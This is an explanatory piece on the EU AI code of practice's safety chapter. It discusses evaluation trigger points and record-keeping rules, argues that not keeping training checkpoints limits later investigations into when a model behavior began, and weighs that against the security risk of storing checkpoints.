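The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, has rules on testing during development. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies when they wrote it.

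Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points". The chapter sets no fixed interval between tests, so signatories may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, but they must describe and justify them in their own safety frameworks. They must also complete a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the EU market, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

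How precisely such tests could date a behavior therefore depends on when the company chooses to run them. If a developer tested at every doubling of training compute, the last two tests in the worked example would fall at steps 700,000 and 1,400,000. If a behavior appeared between them, its onset interval would cover half of pretraining. Tests at stage boundaries would identify the stage in which the behavior appeared but not the step.

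The chapter's documentation rules do not require companies to keep training checkpoints. Signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Someone investigating a model eight years after its release could therefore read the results of a test from the middle of training but might not have the weights needed to repeat it or run a better one.

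The chapter's reasoning about incidents would apply equally well to checkpoints. One recital warns that information leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the incident, and therefore calls for keeping records beforehand. After a serious incident, the company must also report a root cause analysis. If it had kept its checkpoints, it could find out whether the behavior involved began in pretraining or later, which would be much harder with only the finished model.

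The chapter's rules on monitoring after release don't require companies to give independent evaluators earlier checkpoints. Companies give them access to the most capable versions on the market and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. Comparing those versions can show how much the safety measures suppress a behavior, but not when the behavior began.

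Keeping checkpoints also creates a security risk. A checkpoint from late in pretraining is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished base model, and it has had no training to refuse dangerous requests. The code requires companies to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so they must guard every extra copy. An auditor might accept copies in encrypted offline storage, with public hashes and access only under agreed conditions. This would slow an investigation but preserve the evidence.

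National laws or a company's own framework may require more than the code does. For now, an investigator can't count on finding checkpoints. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that an AI system can leave for a criminal investigation, including the base model, training settings and loss records. It says only that intermediate results "might be saved", because training is expensive and can take several attempts. A developer who saves checkpoints just to recover from a crash needs only the latest few and can delete older ones as the run continues.
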